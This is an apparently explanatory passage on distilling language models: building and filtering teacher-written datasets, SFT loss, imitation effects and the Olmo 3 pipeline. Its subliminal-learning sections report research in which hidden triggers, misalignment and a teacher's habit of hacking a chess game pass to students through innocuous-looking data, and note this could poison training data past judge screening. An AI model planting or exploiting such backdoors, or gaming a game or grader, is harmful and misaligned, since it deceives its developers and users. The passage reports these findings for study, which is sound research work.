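|---|---|---|
| Maths | 850,000 | 53,125 |
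| Code | 250,000 | 15,625 |
| Science | 100,000 | 6,250 |

The number of distinct questions in OpenThoughts 3 is a little uncertain, because the code questions were not deduplicated. Lambert's table of dataset sizes lists 1.2 million prompts for it, but that is the number of prompt-and-answer pairs. OpenThoughts 3 therefore has less than a tenth as many questions as Tülu 3, although its text is much longer.

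The maths questions came from a pool of 3 million, of which fewer than one in fifty reached the teacher. Lambert says that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part of building such a dataset. This is consistent with the experiments, in which the largest gains came from the question sources, the question filters and the choice of teacher.

### Ways to pick out the right answers

Rejection sampling is the standard way to keep wrong answers out of the training data. A team samples several answers to each question, checks each final result against an answer key, or runs tests if the answer is code, and trains only on the answers that pass. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) had QwQ-32B answer 1,800 economics questions and put each final choice in a box so that a program could find it. The choice matched the key for 868 questions, and the paper discarded the other 932.

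The losses don't fall evenly. If a teacher gets a question right with probability *p*, then out of *k* answers an average of *kp* survive, and the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a teacher answers an easy question correctly 90 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.9) and a hard one 10 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.1), sampling 16 answers to each and removing the wrong ones leaves an average of 14.4 answers to the easy question and 1.6 to the hard one. The hard question's share of the examples falls from half to a tenth. If the teacher is right only 1 per cent of the time, there is an 85 per cent chance that all 16 answers are wrong and the question drops out of the data.

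Without an answer key, a team can take a majority vote. If 13 of 16 answers to the bookshelf question give 120, two give 24 and one gives 125, the team keeps the 13. This works as long as the teacher gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

A judge model can also read each answer and give it a score or a yes or no. A fastText classifier, a small program that sorts texts by the words in them, takes less compute. Guha and colleagues trained one to tell R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's and kept the answers that looked most like R1's.

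### Keeping the wrong answers

For each subject, the group generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and trained the student on 31,600 of the answers that passed. These are the student's averages with the main filters:

| Filter | Maths | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200 answers) | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
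| Majority vote | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| fastText classifier | 40.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
| Longest answers | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as verifier | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |

The student in the top row trained on twice as much data as the others, so the random half is the proper baseline. Every maths filter the group tried did worse than that baseline, but seven of the eight code filters did better. Filtering therefore improved the code data for the same number of examples, but not by enough to beat keeping everything, and a team that has already generated 63,200 answers may as well use them. This is why OpenThoughts 3 has no answer filter, although the project's first dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, relied on one.

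The "verifier" in the last row was also a poor one. GPT-4o-mini judged whether R1's answer was right from the question and the answer alone, without a key. It is a much weaker model than R1, so when it rejected an answer to a hard problem, the mistake may well have been its own. The row is therefore little evidence about how well filtering against a real key works.

Some side experiments come closer, and their results are mixed. A 7-billion-parameter student did better when trained on an unverified version of OpenThoughts-114K than on the verified one (45.0 against 41.9), but a 32-billion-parameter student did worse (62.1 against 64.5). Verification may matter more for a larger student, perhaps because it already has the habits of reasoning and errors of detail harm it more. In a test with code, the group compared 16,000 examples whose Python answers had passed unit tests, also written by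 GPT-4o-mini, with 16,000 taken at random. The student trained on the random examples scored higher on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (38.5 against 36.0).

Training on wrong answers may do so little harm partly because rejection sampling, which removes them, also removes hard questions. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a student trained on all 1,000 reasoning traces scored 50.0 on AIME 2025, a school maths competition, while one trained on only the 421 correct traces scored 43.3. On HMMT, another competition, the scores were 53.3 and 33.3. The filter had mostly removed long, exploratory traces on difficult problems. But it had also removed more than half of the data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of losing hard questions from that of having fewer examples. The competitions are also short. AIME has 30 problems, so the gap there amounts to two of them.

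The other reason is that a wrong trace can be mostly right. Suppose the teacher explains why there are five choices for the first book and four for the second, writes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and then concludes that this makes 124. A verifier scores the answer zero, but supervised fine-tuning works token by token, and the student should learn nearly every token here.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tests this idea with sets of nearly equal size. Qwen3-4B answered 3,000 prompts 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. Students trained only on the incorrect traces scored almost as well on average as students trained only on the correct ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that students can learn more from model-written traces with wrong final answers than from correct solutions written by people. This fits the earlier finding that students learn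 best from text close to what they would write themselves.

A trace that reaches the right answer can still be bad training data. When a teacher keeps failing on a hard question, one option is to show it the answer and ask for the working. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares traces written this way with traces written without seeing the answer, keeping only correct ones in both groups. Students trained on the answer-conditioned traces performed much worse. A teacher given the answer 120 can argue towards it without having to find it, but a student that copies this approach won't have the answer in advance. Filtering for correctness can't catch this problem, because these traces are all correct.

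The length of a reasoning trace seems to matter more than its correctness. Guha and colleagues removed every trace longer than 8,192 tokens from a set of 12,000 OpenThoughts 3 examples, and the student's average score on four tests fell from 51.4 to 42.3. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it fell to 34.2. Some of this decline is again due to the smaller dataset. They also cut the passages where the teacher reconsiders its reasoning, marked by words such as "wait", which shortened the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 328 and lowered the score to 26.3.

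### Text that no student should copy

Some filters remove answers for reasons other than correctness. Teams remove traces that repeat the same sentence over and over, since a student trained on them may learn to do the same. They also remove traces that hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and answers in which the teacher names itself or its maker, so that the student doesn't identify itself as the teacher. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI checked licences and looked for empty or cut-off answers and mentions of other models or date cutoffs.

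Lambert also counts deduplication and quality filters among the defences against model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare facts and styles. Lambert considers this worry outdated because collapse mostly happens when a single model learns from its own unfiltered text in a loop. OpenThoughts 3 uses a single teacher and doesn't filter its answers, but it copies that teacher only once.

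Overlap with benchmarks needs more care, because a student that has seen the test questions will look better than it is. Guha and colleagues discard a training example if it shares any run of 13 tokens with a test question, or if the two texts are at least 75 per cent similar by this measure:

similarity = 100 × LCS / (length of the longer text)

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. "In how many orders can five books stand on a shelf?" has 51 characters. Changing "five" to "six" leaves 48 of them in common, so the similarity is 94 per cent and the filter removes the example, even though the answer changes to 720. "How many ways are there to line up 5 novels?" is the same problem as the original, but it passes both checks.

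To set the thresholds, the group built a test set of 3,092 contaminated questions and 3,000 clean ones. Some of the contaminated questions were exact copies, while others had synonyms swapped in, formatting changed or text added around them. Together, the two checks missed 12 of the contaminated questions and wrongly removed 1.4 per cent of the clean ones.

### What changed with agents

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise for agents in *OpenThoughts-Agent*. Agents are models that work on a task in turns, giving a computer a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next, so each example is the record of a whole attempt. They ran over 100 experiments with 10,000 attempts each, using Qwen3-8B as the student, and tested the student on repairing software and on other command-line tasks.

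The choice of questions (here, tasks) again mattered most. Across 95 sources of tasks, the student's success rate at repairing real software ranged from zero to 32 per cent. Filtering by length also helped again, as tasks for which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses gave an average of 17.4, against 14.1 for random ones. Tasks with the shortest responses gave 16.0. Their lead over random tasks is small enough to be chance, but it leaves some doubt about whether the filter works by finding difficult tasks. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.3-Codex, was again the worst teacher.

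Two of the earlier lessons needed revising. A mix of four sources scored 18.2, compared with 16.7 for the single best source, because the best source covered only software repair and left the student weak at other tasks. Sixteen sources were still too many, even with 100,000 examples.

Repeated sampling also stopped improving scores when Raoof and colleagues went from 31,600 to 100,000 examples by collecting more attempts at the same tasks. One of their four sources contained only 997 distinct tasks. After they had a model reword these into more than 21,000 versions, without adding new problems, going from 31,600 to 100,000 examples did raise scores, by 7.7 points on software repair. Similar rewording had brought no reliable gain at 10,000 examples. Sixteen answers per question is therefore reasonable for datasets of a certain size, but a team that wants to grow further will need more varied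 questions.

The best filtering rule was to drop attempts with fewer than five turns. Because longer attempts contain more text, the group also compared two sets of equal length, about 145 million tokens each, and the filtered set still scored higher, 18.0 to 14.5. They didn't report a filter for whether an attempt had succeeded, and the final recipe has none.

### The schools question goes through the filters

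Suppose a teacher model answers each running example 16 times. For the bookshelf question, 13 answers end in 120. For the schools question, 11 answers give luck and selection as the cause, and 5 give pressure on heads and teachers.

| Filter | Bookshelf question | Schools question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Keeps the 13 answers that end in 120 | No key exists |
| Majority vote | Keeps the same 13 | Nothing short enough to count |
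| Judge model | Usually works, but a key is better | Works only if the judge sees through a fluent wrong answer |
| Loops, cut-off text, names | Works | Works |
| Duplicates and benchmark overlap | Works on similar wording | Works on similar wording |

The only filters that can still be used for the schools question are those that ignore the answer's meaning, such as checks for completeness, good writing and other companies' names. All five wrong answers could pass every one of these filters.

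A team could make the vote work by having a model group the answers by the cause they give. With this teacher, the vote would then keep the 11 good answers. But another teacher might give the popular misconception in most of its answers, and the vote would then keep those and discard the sound explanations. The same can happen in maths, but an answer key would reveal the error.

Filters on the questions also become less reliable. In maths, a long answer often means that the problem needs a lot of working. A good answer to the schools question takes about a hundred words, so a length filter would probably drop the question and keep prompts that invite an essay.

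Keeping all 16 answers would probably be a mistake, even though wrong answers did little harm in maths. The maths answer that turned 120 into 124 went wrong only at the end of sound working, and another sample would probably contain a different error or none. In the pressure answer, the explanation itself is wrong, so the student can learn nothing useful from it except the tone. The five wrong answers also give the same false cause, so the student would be trained on it five times. And the experiments that found little harm used only tests with answers that a program could check, so a student could have become worse at explaining things without its score falling.

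The closest to direct evidence on whether to keep prompts that nobody can check automatically comes from proof questions, which have no final number to compare with a key. When Guha and colleagues removed them from OpenThoughts-114K, the student's average fell from 41.9 to 39.4. This is weak evidence for keeping such prompts, because most of the fall came from the code tests, where the scores were unusually noisy. Maths fell by only 1.6 points and science rose by 2.3.

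The remaining option is to have people read a sample of the answers. At two minutes per answer, reading a dataset the size of OpenThoughts 3 would take 40,000 hours, or about twenty people working for a year. Reading a random 200 answers takes less than seven hours. If 20 of them are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 6 and 14 per cent. The team won't find the other bad answers this way, but it can see which kinds of prompt produce them and drop those prompts or give them to a different teacher.

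## Training on the teacher's text: what the student learns and what comes with it

Once a team has collected and filtered the answers, it adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's answer to each prompt more probable. This can teach the student the teacher's way of working through problems. The student can also pick up a confident tone without the knowledge behind it, or even a preference that nobody can find in the training text.

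### The loss, token by token

Supervised fine-tuning on teacher text minimises this sum, called the loss:

loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and all the teacher's earlier tokens. The sum covers only the answer, so the student isn't trained to predict the prompt.

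Suppose the student gives four tokens of an answer to the bookshelf question probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.99. The penalties are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 0.01, so two thirds of the loss comes from the third token. That token also gets the strongest push from training, because the push on a token's raw score is proportional to 1 − *p*. The push is fifty times stronger at 0.5 than at 0.99, so training changes almost nothing where the student already agrees with the teacher.

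The loss gives every token equal weight, whatever its role in the answer. A sound explanation of the schools question depends on a few words such as "luck", but these count no more than "the". Longer answers add more terms to the sum. A reasoning trace of 11,600 tokens, the average in one OpenThoughts 3 sample, adds as many as 116 explanations of 100 tokens each.

The student also trains only by predicting how the teacher's text continues, without writing any text of its own. A low loss therefore means that it would continue the teacher's answers well, but it may do worse when it writes the whole answer itself.

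### What DeepSeek's students learned

The best-known case of training on a teacher's text is a set of small models that DeepSeek released with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning, although it expected reinforcement learning to improve the students further.

DeepSeek also tested whether a student could do as well without a teacher. It took Qwen2.5-32B and ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems, then compared the result with the distilled model of the same size:

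| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation did better on every test, but the comparison leaves out the work of training the teacher. R1, a much larger model, had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, and the student copied the results. Smaller models seem to learn less from reinforcement learning without a teacher. In DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter and a 16-billion-parameter model, it brought no meaningful gains on AIME, and the answers became longer and more repetitive. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter maths model was more successful, scoring 22.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 for the ordinary instruction-tuned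 version.

Other teams soon got similar results with their own data, as the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. They mostly used maths and coding problems with R1 traces that they had checked.

The smallest student's scores hint that skill at competition math carries over most easily. With 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 28.9 on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3. It scored 33.8 to GPT-4o's 49.9 on GPQA Diamond, which also requires considerable knowledge of science. It also trailed GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, so missing facts can't fully explain why it did worse outside math.

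None of these tests involves judging an explanation. DeepSeek says that supervised fine-tuning remains crucial for open-ended questions and creative writing, where reliable rewards are hard to define. It warns that relying only on reinforcement learning for such tasks can lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grader.

### When the teacher has little to add

Distillation produces a large gain only if the teacher provides information that the student can't get from the training data. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the 939,000 examples of Tülu 3. It compared Llama students fine-tuned only on the examples with Llama students that also learned from the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter teacher trained on the same examples. The table shows the difference the teacher made, in points, averaged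 over five benchmarks.

| Training examples | 3-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| 20,000 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| 40,000 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 80,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 939,000 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The paper's text mentions a gain of up to 5 points, but the largest gain in its detailed results is 2.4. These gains may also slightly overstate the teacher's contribution, because the distilled students had first gone through SFT on the same examples and so had more training in total.

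Training on the teacher's text didn't help either. The 8-billion-parameter student averaged 50.5 after training on five answers per prompt sampled from the teacher, compared with 51.6 after supervised fine-tuning on the original answers from Tülu 3. Much of Tülu 3 is model-written, so the "no teacher" students were already learning from other models.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the teacher with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had trained on much broader data. With all 939,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter student now gained about 4 points. More data can therefore leave a student with little to gain from one teacher, while distillation from another still helps. The Olmo 3 team also reached a point where further imitation stopped helping.

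A teacher helps most when good examples are scarce. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Liu and colleagues had only 1,100 training examples. A 1-billion-parameter student trained on them scored 26.7 per cent, about what guessing would give on questions with four options. They then had the teacher model write and answer 100,000 similar questions. A student trained on those first, and then on the original examples, scored 70.3 per cent. With an 8-billion-parameter student, the same method raised the score from 78.0 to 85.7 per cent. Part of the smaller student's gain may have come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

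### Style without knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether open models could catch up with ChatGPT by copying its answers, as many people thought two years before R1. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and other public ChatGPT answers.

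About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 per cent of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

Tests with right answers gave a very different picture. These are scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about things that have Wikipedia pages:

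| Training data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation made both students sound more like ChatGPT but worse at factual questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without imitation training did so 13 per cent of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81 per cent of the time. Two separate ChatGPT answers agreed on using a list 83 per cent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent with imitation training.

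One of the paper's examples is similar to the schools question. A user asks why one family of reinforcement-learning methods improves on an older one. ChatGPT gives an overview, a list of differences and a summary, and most of it is correct. The student's answer has the same structure and sounds just as confident, but every difference it claims is false. A rater would have to know the subject already to notice this.

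Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use the knowledge it gained in pretraining, and that open teams should build better base models instead of imitating closed ones. The results from R1's students show that this conclusion was too pessimistic about reasoning. These students had far stronger base models and training data full of worked-out reasoning, and they improved on tests where a pleasant style doesn't raise the score. Their improvement is still consistent with another finding from 2023, that imitation works much better on a narrow task than across everything a model can do, because competition maths is a narrow task with a great deal of available data.

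*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separates skills from facts more cleanly, using invented arithmetic-like operations defined by random lookup tables. A student could answer correctly only if it had learned the table entries. One teacher had learned extra tables, and another had learned a new way of combining familiar ones. The main experiments used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scored text the student generated. The students learned the new way of combining tables well but learned very little of the extra tables.

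That result does not carry over directly to SFT. Facts transferred much better when Tang and Yang reversed the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, so that it penalised the student for giving low probability to things the teacher would say. SFT on sampled answers penalises the same thing. Training on text can therefore teach facts if the text contains them often enough, as the 6,000 targeted questions did, but a general collection of conversations mentions most facts once or not at all.

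### How a student learns to guess

Training on facts the student doesn't know can also do harm. Suppose the teacher answers a question about Tanzania's capital with "The capital is Dodoma", and the student has never learned this. Training makes the student more likely to begin an answer that names a city instead of admitting ignorance, and a few tokens later it makes "Dodoma" more likely.

Training a student model to answer "Dodoma" when asked for the capital of Tanzania teaches it a fact that helps with one question. It also teaches the student to name a city whenever it is asked for a capital, including when it doesn't know the answer. After thousands of such examples, the student has memorised some of the facts and learned to supply a plausible name in all the other cases, even though the teacher was reporting what it knew.

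Gudibande and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid introducing new knowledge during fine-tuning, and they credit the idea to John Schulman and others. Their experiments don't test this argument in isolation. Their student models' answers did become both more assured and less accurate, but the researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to a mismatch between conversational training data and short-answer tests.

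Explanations may be open to the same problem. A student model may learn to name a cause, describe how it works and draw a conclusion, as the teacher does, without learning how selection produces regression to the mean. The easiest part to learn is that a "why" question gets a cause. If asked why the children of very tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents, such a student might confidently answer that diet is the cause.

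### One unfamiliar token in a thousand

Another weakness of SFT is that the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. When the student generates its own text, it eventually picks a token that the teacher would hardly ever have used there. It then has to continue text unlike anything in its training data, which makes another such token more likely. Tang and Yang call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and the resulting build-up of mistakes is called compounding error.

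Small risks add up quickly over long answers. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking the student off familiar ground, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens never leaves it is 0.999ⁿ:

| Length of answer | Chance of staying on familiar ground |
|---|---|
| 130 tokens (the schools question) | 88% |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.7% |
| 11,600 tokens (an average OpenThoughts 3 trace) | about 1 in 110,000 |

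The calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every token, and it counts departures, which are not necessarily failures. R1's students were trained only on teacher text and still solve problems that take thousands of tokens, so they must often recover from departures. One reason may be that R1's traces include wrong turns followed by corrections, with many passages beginning with "wait", which gives the students examples of recovery to learn from.

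Errors have less room to build up in a short explanation, but the student also has fewer chances to recover from them. If a student opens its answer to the schools question by saying that low scores put pressure on teachers, the most natural continuation is more about pressure. On-policy distillation addresses this problem by training the student on its own text, but it requires running the teacher throughout training.

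### A love of owls in a list of numbers

Guessing and compounding error at least show up in the student's answers to relevant questions. Some inherited traits have no visible connection to the training data at all. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, with an experiment that ran as follows:

1. Tell a teacher model in its instructions that it loves owls.
2. Give it a few three-digit numbers and ask it to continue the list.
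3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

The student, GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl about 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. The group also used a teacher misaligned by earlier training. Students trained on its numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly a tenth of ordinary questions, even though the filter had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

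The student picked up the preference only when it and the teacher came from the same base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher, for instance, did not pass the preference to a Qwen student. This is a reason to think the lists contained no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the shared starting point matters. Its core takes only a few lines. Let the teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and let training then move the teacher by a small step Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how much each output changes with each parameter. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this is towards or away from the teacher, multiply the two steps together:

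Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = |*J*Δ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from it for any inputs, even lists of numbers. The argument fails if the two models start with different parameters, because the difference in their outputs then mostly reflects those different starts.

The theorem covers one small step by a teacher whose parameters have changed. In the owl experiment, the teacher had only received an instruction, and the student trained for many steps on sampled text. The theorem helps explain the effect but doesn't predict its strength.

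### Which training runs pass the trait on

Attempts to repeat the experiment on open models had mixed results. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports strong transfer of a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a whole statement such as "AI is superior to humans".

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, suspected that the transfer was caused by LoRA, a common training shortcut that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's capacity depends on a number called its rank. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained the full model. Transfer also depended on the surrounding text. One student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers when the test used the same standard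 instructions as the training and in 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) contradicted part of that conclusion. The earlier comparison had used the same learning rate, the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the preference transferred most strongly at the lowest rank. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 per cent of the time, and a fully trained student did so 3 per cent of the time. With 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly. These figures are at the high end because Feng and colleagues report each set-up at the learning rate that produced the most transfer.

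Their explanation is that a student can fit the lists either by memorising them or by adopting the teacher's bias, which makes all the lists a little more probable. Memorising is harder when the add-on is small or the dataset is huge. This would be a problem for large distillation projects, because more data from a biased teacher would make the bias easier to learn.

The teacher's bias leaves only tiny traces in the data, and someone reading the lists would see ordinary numbers. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much each token reflected the bias and found that the five strongest tokens in a sequence carried about 70 per cent of the total on average. Earlier work showed that the bias still transfers to the student when it trains only on the positions where differently biased teachers would choose different tokens, and that leaving those positions out weakens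 the transfer.

A related effect can cross between different base models. In phantom transfer, described by Feng and colleagues, a teacher with a preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests, and filters remove every answer that refers to the country. Students trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) links transfer across models to prompts that cover a broad range of subjects. Follow-up work found that the preference transferred because the answers kept faint signs of it in their meaning, and that people and judge models could often spot these signs.

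For a team distilling explanations, this second route is probably the greater risk. Explanations can carry a slant in many ways, such as which examples the teacher picks or whose objections it gives weight to, and a student from any family can learn it. The numerical kind of transfer is more relevant when the teacher and student share a base model. This is the case when specialist versions of one base model are distilled back into another copy of it, but not necessarily when the teacher and student only belong to the same family. QwQ-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, for example, have different parameters from the start.

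### Skills, triggers and cheating

A fondness for owls is harmless. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether traits of more consequence could pass through unrelated data, again with a shared base model:

- **A skill.** They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 everyday requests, and removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on the answers improved at letter counting from 27 to 44 per cent. A control student, trained on the base model's answers to the same requests, stayed at 27. In a modified set-up, the student reached 60 per cent.
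- **A hidden trigger.** A teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number lists did the same for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and for none with male names.
- **Cheating.** A teacher tried to hack the game whenever it played chess against a computer it couldn't beat fairly. A student trained on its number lists tried to in 58 per cent of games, against 11 per cent for the untrained model.

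The trigger and chess figures come from students that learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, which gives a hidden trait more ways to reach the student. The trigger also passed through text alone in a second set-up that biased the teacher differently and used 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000. Text alone also passed on letter counting, which the base model could already do weakly. But when the skill was completely new, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, only a student that saw the probabilities made progress. Ordinary SFT therefore seems to pass on complicated hidden traits less easily, but Dubiński and colleagues were looking for cases where transfer works and did not measure how common it is.

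People could also exploit these effects. Feng and colleagues describe hidden transfer as a way to poison training data and plant triggers. Screening the text may not prevent this. In phantom transfer, the judge model that screened the answers was told the target and asked to look for even subtle signs of the preference, but the student still picked it up.

Some of the traits a student picks up unintentionally are welcome. Gudibande and colleagues' students produced less toxic text the more they imitated ChatGPT, because they copied its refusals as well as its lists. Whether a trait is welcome or not, a team learns more about it from testing the student than from reading the data. As Dubiński and colleagues did, the team can train a second student on the same prompts with answers from the unmodified base model, then compare the two. Feng and colleagues advise asking everyday questions as well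 as direct ones. When asked for their favourite animal, many of their students answered "Qwen", but they then mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects.

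## Olmo 3: a complete open pipeline, stage by stage

Imitating a teacher is usually only the first stage of post-training. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) followed it with preference training and reinforcement learning, and published the data, code and intermediate models from every stage. Outsiders can look up which teacher wrote which examples and see how each stage changed the model's scores.

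Ai2 released the Olmo 3 models on 20 November 2025 and an update, Olmo 3.1, on 12 December. They have 7 or 32 billion parameters, and the Think versions write a reasoning trace before they answer. Training the first 32B Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, only nine of them for post-training. Distillation began before post-training, when Ai2 mixed reasoning traces from other models, including QwQ and Gemini, into the later part of base training.

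### Two main teachers for 2.27 million examples

Ai2 calls its post-training datasets Dolci. The SFT set for the 7B Think model has 2,268,468 examples. The 32B version has about 15,000 fewer, because the team removed more irrelevant prompts and more answers that named another model as the author.

| Subject | Examples | Teacher | Check on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 857,566 | Mostly QwQ-32B | Only for 104,569 from an already verified dataset |
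| Code | 669,354 | Mostly QwQ-32B | Tests for 466,677 Python answers |
| Precise instructions | 358,915 | QwQ-32B | A program tests every condition |
| Other languages and tables | 103,578 | DeepSeek-R1 | None |
| Science | 99,269 | QwQ-32B | None |
| Chat | 89,854 | DeepSeek-R1 | None |
| Safety | 89,642 | DeepSeek-R1 | None |

Another 290 examples teach the model that it is Olmo. Precise instructions are requests with conditions that a program can test, such as a minimum number of words. QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers to each Python problem, and the team kept those that passed tests GPT-4.1 had written.

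About 41 per cent of the examples passed some test of correctness. The largest unchecked block is in maths, where answer keys are common. Ai2 took it from OpenThoughts 3 and kept that dataset's 16 unfiltered answers per question. Where an answer had hit the original 16,000-token limit, Ai2 had QwQ-32B write a new one of up to 32,000 tokens, and discarded any that were still unfinished.

The schools question would fall under chat, which makes up 4 per cent of the examples. R1's answer would enter the training set whether it explained the rise by luck or by pressure on teachers, because the chat filters were based on other criteria, such as safety labels, endless repetition, and traces with 5 per cent or more Chinese characters.

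To decide what belonged in the mix, the team trained a test model on 100,000 OpenThoughts examples, and then further models on those examples plus up to 100,000 from one other source. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Average of nine tests | Maths (MATH) | Code (HumanEval+) | Instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts only | 39.2 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
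| + safety | 40.9 | 74.2 | 31.7 | 40.9 | 33.0 |
| + conversations | 44.2 | 74.0 | 28.7 | 48.8 | 38.5 |
| + precise instructions | 45.9 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 70.4 | 34.2 |
| + verified dataset | 47.3 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 53.4 | 26.9 |

Nearly every source improved the score on at least one test, so the final mix includes some of each. Most also lowered at least one score. Adding conversations doubled the chat score but lowered the code score by almost 7 points. Only the verified dataset raised all nine scores. Each addition also made the training set up to twice as large, so part of any gain may come from having more data.

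The team trained the full model on this mix for two passes, at several learning rates. The final 32B SFT model is a weighted average of two of these runs. The team used benchmarks to narrow down the candidates, but people also read the models' answers to informal questions before choosing. Ai2 calls this a "vibe test".

### Worse answers that made the model better

Ai2 then tried more imitation, this time of reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, and the model got worse. The team measured this on a 7B development model:

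| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on an early Dolci mix | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| + SFT on Qwen3-32B's traces | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| + the same traces in preference pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Ai2 suspects that the new traces were weaker than the data the student had already learned from. That is hard to reconcile with Qwen3-32B's own average of 83.2 on these tests, well above the student's. The traces may instead have been a poor fit for the student, but no experiment distinguishes between the two explanations.

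For the last row, the team paired each trace with an answer to the same prompt from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller with an average of 35.1, and trained the student to prefer the larger model's answer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced this idea. It proposes that a student can learn from the difference in quality (the delta) between two answers, even when neither is better than the student's own.

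Their simplest experiment counted bold headings. A small Llama model put 5.9 of them in an average answer before training. Geng and colleagues then trained copies of it on answers with two or three headings each:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
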